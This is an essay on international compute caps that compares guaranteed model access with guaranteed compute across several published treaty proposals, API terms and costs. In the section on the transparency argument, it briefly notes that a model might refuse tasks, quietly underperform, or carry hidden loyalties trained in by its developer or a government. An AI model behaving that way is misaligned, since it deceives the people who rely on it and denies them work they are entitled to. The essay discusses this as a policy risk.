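# Guaranteed Access to AI Models or Guaranteed Computing Power: Two Ways to Share AI Under a Global Compute Cap

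## What a compute cap limits and what is left to share

A compute cap is a proposed international limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such limit exists, though researchers have drafted several treaties that would create one. Most countries that joined would give up the option of building a model to rival the strongest, and their governments would presumably want something in return. The states that host the leading AI companies and chip makers could offer guaranteed access, which would let other countries use models trained by a few permitted developers. Or they could offer guaranteed compute, which would give a country chips, or time on chips, to train and run its own models. The value of either promise depends on the details of the cap.

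### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to calculate an answer to a question. The weights start out random. In training, a program makes the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a great many repetitions, the model can write code or summarise a contract. Each arithmetic operation the chips perform is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP in a training run is its training compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that this total depends mainly on the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the developer trains the model on it. Models have tended to become more capable as developers used more training compute.

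Inference means running a finished model to get answers. A single answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but the total across all users is large. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI, OpenAI used roughly half its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference for around a billion users. Both jobs run on specialised chips in large data centres, so guaranteeing access to a model also requires somebody to set aside chips to answer the recipient's questions.

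What a recipient can do with a model depends on whether the recipient has its weights, a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep it on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which carries a customer's request to those computers and returns the answer without giving the customer a copy of the weights.

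Sastry and colleagues also explain why treaty drafters target chips. Data, training methods and weights are easy to copy and hard to keep from people. Chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a government can count them and refuse to sell them.

### One draft in detail

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote one of the fullest drafts of a cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their aim is to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do so safely. They would prefer to limit what models can do. Since nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, they limit operations instead. The United States and China would lead a coalition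 of states that enforces these rules:

| What the rule covers | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model, including models older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
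| Chips in one place or on one network | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor.

The limit above which training is banned, 10^24 FLOP, is low. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would also have exceeded it. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but regulators use it to identify models for extra duties, and developers may exceed it.

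Many existing models fall in the band below the ban line. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), while Scher and colleagues count only 50 to 100 above 10^24. A government that wanted a mid-sized national model would very likely find itself in this band. Under the draft, it must report the training run to the coalition's technical body before the run starts, and provide all the training code, supervised access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the site, must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can demand copies of the model during training and order a pause.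 A state with enough chips would therefore still need the consent of two foreign governments to train a model of this size, and a compute guarantee that left out that consent would be worth much less than the number of chips suggests.

The 16-chip limit exists to make the other limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and almost no hobbyist owns that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take two years to reach the banned level of training compute with them. Larger clusters must be kept in facilities that inspectors can visit, though the owners keep title to the chips and can still use them remotely. In practice, the rule covers the whole industry. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks each used between roughly 600,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that a single data centre had reached 300,000 by June 2025.

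The draft keeps inference on existing models legal, so there is still something to share. Companies could keep selling their current services on monitored chips, and a recipient state could run any open-weight model it liked. Scher and colleagues allow this because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. They add that if models came to automate much of AI research, controls would have to extend to inference, which would be more invasive. Those controls could restrict what both guarantees offer, since each is largely a promise about running models.

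The limits would also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year as training methods improve. A cap on compute does little to stop those improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on total operations from caps on hardware and tests both against a catalogue of past innovations. Even a cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. For this reason, the MIRI draft also bans research into better general training methods and lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately. The change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. A state that accepted chips under such a treaty might be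 allowed to do less with them over time, even as better methods made the chips more useful each year.

### Equal and unequal caps

The MIRI draft sets an equal cap on paper. An American company and a Kenyan university would face the same limit of 10^24 FLOP, although the United States and China would hold the vetoes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes an equal cap. Every party would prohibit models above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military use, and developers between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow proper safeguards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, whose thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

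Other designs reserve frontier training for a single body or project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes making it illegal for anyone except one international body to train models above a set amount of compute. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), member states ban frontier training outside a joint project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes. Countries outside the project that stop training frontier models receive benefits that include "cheap restricted API access". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which a project of the United States and its allies could carry out the frontier training runs, while other states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

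A licensed developer is an organisation with permission, which others lack, to train the most capable models allowed under the cap. It could be a company, a consortium or an international laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten found licensing of developers or users in only two of the eight proposals they reviewed, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre. The MIRI draft has inspectors approve training runs one at a time and does not license organisations. This may differ little from licensing in practice, because if inspectors kept approving the same few laboratories, those laboratories would effectively be licensed developers. The draft also lets the technical body authorise runs above 10^24 for purposes its director deems safe, such as medical technology, unless the United States or China objects. A series of such exceptions could make an equal cap unequal.

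For a state weighing the two guarantees, the most important feature of the treaty is probably whether the cap is the same for everyone. Under an equal cap, a country with enough chips and people who know how to use them may train up to the same limit as everyone else, so guaranteed compute could in principle let it match any new model in the world. Losing access to foreign models would hurt, but it could build a substitute. Now suppose that the limit for ordinary states is 10^24 FLOP and that a licensed developer trains at the scale of Grok 4. The developer would use 500 times as much training compute as the recipient is allowed, and no quantity of chips would let the recipient lawfully close that gap. The recipient could still use its compute to run open-weight models and train smaller ones, but it could get the best models only through access, on whatever terms the licensed developer and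 its government set.

Even an equal cap would start from an unequal position, because it restricts new training but doesn't redistribute existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but the other models remain on their developers' servers. Once a ban on larger runs took effect, no newcomer could lawfully train at the scale of those older models, and the companies that owned them would keep their lead for as long as the limits and the research ban held. A state with guaranteed compute could run the public models, but it would need guaranteed access to use the private ones.

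### What states could share

The bargain over a compute cap is part of a wider discussion of "benefit sharing", meaning efforts to speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the options by what is shared. States or companies can share the resources that go into AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems, through applications, APIs or open models. Or they can share money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. Guaranteed compute belongs to the first group and guaranteed access to the second. Money is normally the most flexible option, but it is less useful under a cap, because a state cannot use it to buy chips that the treaty denies it or access to a model that the owner declines to offer.

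Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing, and these favour different guarantees. One is economic growth in poorer countries. Access to models may well be enough for that, since a clinic needs a working model but not a training cluster. Another is technological self-determination, which they define as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own people's values and interests, without undue outside control. This motive favours guaranteed compute, but the terms also matter. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier who withdraws a promised benefit can leave the recipient more vulnerable than before, and that conditions such as a ban on developing competing models could defeat the purpose of sharing.

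The last motive is geopolitical. A leading state may share to win allies, gain markets for its companies or draw others into a safety agreement. The promise of a share could also make a rival less inclined to race, because losing would harm it less. But Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which sharing the technology itself narrows the gap and tempts a laggard back into the race. This gives a supplier a reason to prefer offering model access over sharing compute. They also observe that those who want self-determination see dependence as a defect, while a supplier with foreign-policy aims may see it as an advantage. Two sides in a cap negotiation could therefore agree to the same clause even though one wants dependence and the other wants to avoid it.

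Much of the world can already buy access to AI models. In January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were on sale in most countries, with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the exceptions. A guarantee would make providing access an obligation. An access guarantee is a binding promise that a state and its firms and residents may use the models that licensed developers train. To be meaningful, it would have to specify which models are covered, how much they can be used, at what price, and on what grounds the supplier may refuse. A compute guarantee is a binding promise of chips or chip time that a state may use to train and run its own models within the cap. It would have to specify how many chips are provided, where they are located, who replaces them, and whether they come with permission for the larger training runs.

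These promises can be compared on proliferation, sovereignty, cultural fit and leverage. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities, whether to a criminal with a stolen account or to a government that intends to break the cap. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising the benefit-sharing report, think that handing over resources is riskier, but that access also needs careful rules against misuse. Sovereignty is the recipient's power to decide what its AI does, under its own laws, and who sees its data. Cultural fit is how well the models handle the recipient's languages and values, which is a concern because, as Dennis and colleagues note, most leading models work best for English speakers. Leverage is what a supplier can extract by threatening to stop supplying AI access or chips. Even a sovereign recipient can be subject to leverage, since a state may have full legal authority over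 a data centre on its own soil but still depend on a foreign government for new chips, which typically last only a few years.

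## What published proposals offer states that give up frontier training

Published proposals for compute caps devote far more text to what states would give up than to what they would get in return. The promise to other countries is often a single sentence, and readers have to infer from the other rules whether it could become a promise of chips, models or neither.

### Promises without amounts

Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty, which would ban models above 10^24 FLOP, has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI. Each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute those benefits globally. The duty would be the same for every party, whether the United States or Malawi. The article doesn't mention chips, models, money or a deadline. A country that received nothing would have to argue that the others had failed to collaborate in good faith, and the treaty leaves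 such disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose.

Other articles of the treaty limit the benefits that states could be offered. Parties must prohibit the possession and use of models above the limit as well as their development. Read literally, this rule would take Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 out of service, and an access guarantee could cover only models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Parties must also test emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and the drafters give withdrawing API access as an example. A supplier state would therefore have to promise access while keeping a tested way to cut it off. The treaty is less strict about chips, since a state may own a large cluster if it reports it, but nobody has to supply one.

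Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition whose members could receive "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". The offer takes up one sentence of the main text, and "AI infrastructure" could mean chips delivered to the member, time on chips in another country or just a connection to somebody else's models. "Allowed use" is clearer because it is defined by the draft's limits on training, which leave room for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The offer could become a guarantee of either model access or computing power, but only for work the draft doesn't ban. In return, members would accept monitoring of their chips and limits on their research.

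Scher and colleagues may offer states little because they think most would join anyway, either because they understood the danger or because they would find it hard to refuse the United States and China together. They also keep economic sanctions in reserve. States that stayed outside would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, so part of the benefit of joining, for a small country, is being able to keep buying the chips and equipment it can buy today.

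A recipient state would also have little say over the terms. The council that governs the agreement starts with the United States and China, and could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, might qualify, but most recipients would not. Because the halt could last for decades, a state would be signing up for long-term use of roughly the models that exist when it signs. The main text sets no quantities or prices for that use.

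### Chips and models in return for regulation

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge is more specific about conditions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he describes two arrangements that would share different things with different states.

The first is the rule that ties imports of advanced chips to an international agency's approval of a state's AI regulation. Belfield calls it a Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons. A compliant state could buy as many chips as it could afford, and a state that fell short could fix its regulation and ask for another assessment. This right to buy comes close to a compute guarantee, but it obliges no company to sell at a particular price or to reserve chips for poorer customers. Belfield expects frontier runs to continue in compliant states under supervision, so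 these states would give up unsupervised training but not frontier training itself. He concedes that critics could see the same unfair divide as in the nuclear treaty, and that large chip buyers without effective regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the limits.

The second arrangement is the allied frontier project, whose members could include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Belfield considers two ways to let members use the resulting model and doesn't choose between them. The project could offer an API from one place, which would protect the weights and lower the risk of misuse. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which would fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) for local purposes and sell API access at home. Running the model in several countries could be more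 efficient and give users faster answers. Belfield compares this second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. The international agency would check that the licensed bodies did not copy the model or fine-tune it in ways that made it dangerous.

Over time the project could undercut the chip agreement. In a later phase, manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Once it had trained a model on them and moved to the next generation, it could sell or transfer the old ones to licensed bodies in member states. A country could therefore meet every condition for importing advanced chips and still be unable to buy the newest ones. Belfield thinks Washington would probably make the project's decisions and consult its allies, who could leave if unhappy. He suggests the F-35 fighter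 programme as a model, in which a partner's tier reflects how much it paid and determines its place in the queue.

Belfield discusses countries outside the alliance only in a footnote. He argues that the Global South should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. He adds that many international agreements are closer to deals, in which poorer states receive benefits in exchange for something, such as genetic resources. Misuse of AI in a poorer country could harm rich ones, so it might be worth offering benefits in exchange for cooperation on safety. He leaves the terms of such a deal, and these countries' bargaining power, to further research.

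### Open research and rented compute

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, makes the broadest offer. The group, which also wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, calls the scenario Plan A and recommends it. In it, the United States and China take joint control of new AI chips, track down nearly all existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. The two countries delay superintelligence until 2040.

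Other states join as what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In exchange for following the rules, they get "data centers on their territory, access to the AIs" and a share of the wealth that AI creates. The offer therefore combines both guarantees with money. But Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, describes it as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI on its own. The two leading powers could therefore easily reduce these benefits. The account gives no figure for any state's share, although it puts the starting value of a citizen's dividend at $25,000 a year in 2033.

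A country that hosts a data centre might not control the chips inside it. Under Plan A, the United States would build new capacity in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Each power's chips would sit near its rival, where it could not defend them. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips as it left, and both powers would rely on smaller reserves agreed in advance. Mongolia might gain rent and jobs from such a site, but it could not count on having the chips in a crisis.

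Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, a government that wanted to do its own research would rent compute. The plan separates data centres into two types. Inference centres run approved models and release only verified outputs, so that the weights cannot leak. Research centres host experiments and training, and technology companies own and operate them. Anyone may buy compute in a research centre and get the same access to frontier development as the companies' own staff. For example, a university in Nairobi could run experiments on a half-trained frontier model or watch how its error falls during training. The plan distributes research compute through a market, so the university would need the money to pay for it.

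The supplement's preferred scheme, "total research transparency", would also make nearly all frontier research public. The weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay in a closed database that no human can read directly. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a second database inside the research centre. Outsiders could request material from this second database, but the centre could send out only about one megabyte per second in total, and an auction would decide whose request went first. Everything sent out would also go into a free public archive, so a state that could not afford to bid could still read what others had paid to extract.

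The scheme is meant mainly to reduce bad decisions by governments and companies. Its authors think outside experts could correct more of these decisions if they could see the evidence. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by someone who had just run a months-long public review of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, supports the scheme on similar grounds, arguing that it would make the rules easier to write and enforce. The scheme's second aim is to make abuse of power harder, which is why helping other countries catch up matters.

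Their argument also counts against relying on an access guarantee. Customers can buy access to ChatGPT or Claude today, and the models normally follow their instructions, but a model may refuse some tasks or quietly do them badly. Its developer could train hidden loyalties into it, or a government could secretly order the developer to do so. In a crisis, the company or state that controls the model has the power, whatever its customers have paid for. They therefore want many companies in many countries to have models of similar strength. Publishing the core algorithms would help companies that are behind, and it would make it easier for governments to agree on a slower pace, which would give those companies more time. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if competitors could copy it at once.

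If this worked, it would make guaranteed compute more valuable. A country that receives chips today also needs to know how to train a competitive model, and the leading companies keep much of that knowledge secret. Under Plan A, it could read the methods, though it would still have to assemble some of the data itself. Access to models would still matter in the meantime, because the plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so there would be no recent ones to download. A Plan A author has since said the plan would still work reasonably well without this ban.

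That reply came in a discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that mainly faults Plan A for having no procedure for deciding what anyone may do with the compute. In the scenario, countries ban a training practice when most of them consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". When American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new method, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. The critic doubts that either power would let third countries cast the deciding vote. The Plan A author answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even loose bargaining, with open research, would improve on the present. That may be true for the United States and China, but a smaller state would be accepting chips without knowing which uses the two powers might later forbid.

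### Building together instead of accepting an offer

Mid-sized economies could refuse all of these offers and build their own models. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that they pool chips, researchers and data to do so. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, leaving roughly 5% for everyone else. The blueprint argues that mid-sized economies acting alone must either adopt foreign systems and risk coercion, or fall behind and become weaker economically and militarily. According to the blueprint, the compute that European and similar countries have, plan or could soon obtain is likely to be enough for frontier models within the next few years, though keeping up after that would probably take much more investment.

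Under this plan, only the members guarantee anything, and only to one another. Each would contribute resources and share in the result, but the key findings do not specify how members would divide the chips or who would hold the weights. The plan also does not fit easily with a compute cap. The MIRI draft would forbid the joint model outright, and the group would need a licence under a cap that reserved frontier training for licensed developers.

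The ability to build a competitive model together may matter in a cap negotiation mostly as bargaining power, because states that have it would give up more by signing and could ask for more in return. Belfield considers a similar threat by American allies to build a model without the United States. The Netherlands and East Asia could supply the chips, Britain and Canada the researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia cheap electricity. He thinks this threat might persuade the United States to include them properly. But he calls it very much a second-best option, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China and might not dare to exclude it.

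### Whether more trainers make the world safer

Whether a compute guarantee is wise depends on whether it is good for more states to be able to train advanced models. Scher and colleagues think it is dangerous. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They also worry about concentrated power, and write that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They propose that nobody build it until governments have institutions that can handle it.

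Belfield also prefers fewer trainers, but he wants to end up with a working project. Merging the leading efforts would reduce the number of frontier developers worldwide from perhaps four to perhaps one. He accepts that this concentrates power and asks for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. In exchange, he expects better security and less pressure to cut corners in a race. The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view. It sees many developers in many countries as a protection against dictatorship, because people whose own government uses AI for propaganda might be able to turn to a foreign model that gives truthful answers.

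Nobody in this debate wants large training runs in unmonitored data centres, and Plan A would share knowledge much more freely than unsupervised chips. Its transparency supplement roughly estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under its preferred scheme, against 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities. The supplement accepts the leak because it treats poor regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. Critics object that published research could let many groups advance suddenly. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued for penalties on sharing new methods, but conceded that if Washington withheld research from foreign powers, they would invest more in their own. Denying countries the means to train models could therefore lead some to start training that otherwise would not have.

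The danger of adding one more monitored developer remains in dispute. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a Brazilian one could not restrain an American one, and every additional project adds another chance of disaster. Plan A avoids part of this problem by pausing at systems about as capable as the best human experts, which its authors think people could keep contained. Below that level, who owns the models matters more, and several owners could restrain one another. The authors are not certain of this. Plan A includes a complete shutdown of large-scale AI research as an alternative, which one author wrote in the same discussion "might even be better than Plan A". A shutdown would leave little reason to guarantee anyone compute for training, though states would still need chips to run existing models.

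## How guaranteed access to models would work

Under an access guarantee, a recipient state would normally use models through an API and would not control most of the steps between its request and the answer.

### One request from a ministry

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a frontier model to summarise reports of an unexplained fever from forty hospitals. Its software gathers the reports, adds instructions and sends the text over the internet with a secret key that identifies the ministry's account. Up to this point the ministry controls everything, including what it sends.

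The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model, then checks the key. The account must be active, belong to a permitted customer in a permitted country, have enough money to pay and be under its usage limit. The developer sets most of these rules, subject to its own government's laws. It can also stop serving all foreign users. Foreign users of two American models lost access in June 2026.

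The developer's filters could also limit the ministry's access. Developers treat questions about biology, including those about an outbreak, as sensitive because the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the American company Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model, a weaker model answers many questions on biology and cybersecurity instead. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. The ministry could apply for looser filters through a verification programme, but Anthropic would decide whether to grant them.

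The request then reaches a data centre, where chips run the model and produce the answer one token (a word fragment) at a time. The developer decides which data centre to use and whose requests go first, but it may not own the data centre, so access can also depend on the owner. Customers can pay for some control over location. OpenAI, for example, charges 10% more to process data in a chosen region. The answer then returns to Nairobi, and the developer bills for the tokens. Anthropic also keeps the text for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

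### Terms that would give the promise content

A supplier could keep a bare promise of "access" by offering an old model, at a high price, whenever it had chips to spare. To rule that out, a guarantee would have to settle at least seven things:

| Term | One clause that would bind the supplier |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model the developer sells to anyone, within a fixed number of days of the first sale |
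| Quota | A number of tokens per day and of requests at one time |
| Price | No more than any other customer pays for the same model and speed |
| Priority in a shortage | The same percentage cut as customers in the supplier state |
| Permitted users | A list that says whether hospitals, firms and residents count, or only ministries |
| Retirement of a model | Several months' notice, with the old model running until the recipient has tested its replacement |
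| Capabilities | Filtered models for general use and full ones for vetted public bodies |

The list of guaranteed models is hard to write because developers no longer sell their strongest models to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of large firms, citing the model's unprecedented ability to attack computer systems (Fortune, 2026). By September the company was releasing models in pairs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. OpenAI sells a cybersecurity model only to approved customers, at two and a half times the token price of its general flagship, and Google Cloud lists separate "Cyber Permissive" versions of its Gemini models. A guarantee of all "generally available" models would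 therefore leave out the ones a national cybersecurity agency most needs.

A daily quota can also fail to provide access at the hours when users need it. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic was metering tokens on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, which is 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. in Nairobi. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, tokens cost twice as much during peak hours, which cover 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Nairobi. Developers also already sell priority. Anthropic charges double for a faster version of Fable 5.2, while OpenAI takes 40% off some background work if the customer can wait up to eight hours. A ministry might be willing to wait overnight for a budget analysis, but a hospital could not wait that long for urgent work, so a guarantee might need separate quotas for urgent and routine work.

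Companies differ widely in how much notice they give before retiring a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Microsoft, which resells other companies' models, sets the retirement date 18 months after launch but reserves the right to retire a model sooner in an emergency. DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash on the day it launched the successor. It temporarily sent requests for the old model to the new one, so customers' software kept working, but with a model they had not tested.

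These periods matter to public bodies that take a long time to approve a model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year to the day after releasing it, so hospitals that waited six months for a regulator to approve it would have had only six months to use it. Today a customer who loses an old model usually gets a better one. Under a cap that stopped larger training runs, there might be no better one, so the recipient would have more reason to insist that the old model stay in service. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so if the cap led to fewer new models, the supplier would also have less reason to refuse.

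### What ten billion tokens a day would cost

Suppose the guarantee covers 10 billion tokens a day. At p dollars per million tokens, that costs 10,000 × p dollars a day, or 3.65 million × p dollars a year. Developers charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text it reads. If four-fifths of the tokens are input, then p = 0.8 × input price + 0.2 × output price. At list prices in December 2026, the yearly bill would be:

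| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | p | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $14.40 | $52.6 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $7.20 | $26.3 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.66 million |

The frontier models in the first row cost 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. The same tokens from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another cheap model, would cost about 5.8 million yuan (less than $1 million) a year at the off-peak prices TechNode (2026) reported.

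The real bill for a frontier model could be much lower than the table suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a test run of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85. At that rate, $0.85 per million tokens, the ministry's quota would cost $3.1 million a year. The rate is probably this low because a model working through a long task rereads much of the same text at every step, and developers discount repeated input heavily. Repeated input to Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. A budget for guaranteed access should therefore start from a trial of the actual work.

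Ten billion tokens a day is a lot for one ministry but not for a whole country. Divided among 50 million people, it comes to 200 tokens each, or roughly 150 English words. The same quota would cover a hundred of AISI's long test runs, each an attempt at a job that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. If AI agents came to do much of a country's office work, the quota would have to grow many times over.

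### Why buying access may not be enough

A government without guaranteed access could buy tokens like any other customer, but Leicht argues in *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay on AI policy, that this will become unreliable. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to attackers, so its developer may give trusted defenders access months before everyone else. Leicht expects the American government to require this practice and to put American interests first. When Anthropic announced its Mythos partners, he writes, officials in allied countries found only American corporations on the list.

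Developers also want to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Leicht argues that developers cannot recover their research costs if someone can copy a model within six months, and he expects stricter identity checks and more limits by country. A state that used its guaranteed access to draw billions of tokens a day for unspecified users could look much like a distiller, so the developer would probably insist on knowing who those users were.

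The more basic argument is about capacity. A software company can sell another copy at almost no cost, so it wants every customer it can get. An AI developer has to use chips for each answer, and during a shortage it could use those chips to serve somebody else. A small country therefore gains little bargaining power by being a customer.

Events in early 2026 support this. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying Anthropic customers were hitting usage limits and outages. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a company that bought too much could go bankrupt. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion in April, up from $9 billion late the previous year, growth that is very hard to plan for. OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free chips.

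Since then, access has improved more than Leicht feared, at least for ordinary use. Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, doubled the usage limits on its coding product and ended the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers. Leicht wrote that frontier capabilities had been getting more expensive for years, but Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies sell these models widely. Only the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology have lasted, so Leicht's security argument has held up better than his scarcity argument.

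A compute cap could ease a shortage at first, because chips freed from banned training runs could be used to run models for users instead. A treaty that also limited chip production would bring the shortage back. Leicht's remedy is a deal that both adds capacity and secures access. Allied countries would offer American companies cheap power for data centres in return for contracts that always include frontier models.

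### How far behind the substitutes are

The usual reply to Leicht is that a state can wait, because a cheap or open-weight model will soon do the same work. He answers that this year's best model will be cheap next year, but rivals and attackers will have a better one by then. How much that matters depends on how long the state has to wait and what it uses the model for.

Estimates of the wait range from about three months to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, reports that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Also in May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report,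 the model looked about as capable as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

*How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers, so the longer lag is probably the better estimate for a ministry whose problems are unfamiliar to the models.

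In cybersecurity, AISI found in mid-2026 that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure is six to seven months. But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, then Moonshot AI's newest model and due for open release that month, on a simulated attack against a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

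The testers had switched off the American models' filters, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A national security team whose guarantee covered only filtered models might therefore do better using an open model for some of its work, despite the gap.

For everyday work, the reply to Leicht is stronger. A clinic that needs clear summaries, for example, loses little by using a model that is six months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. AISI also notes that no provider can alter or retire an open model once people are using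 it.

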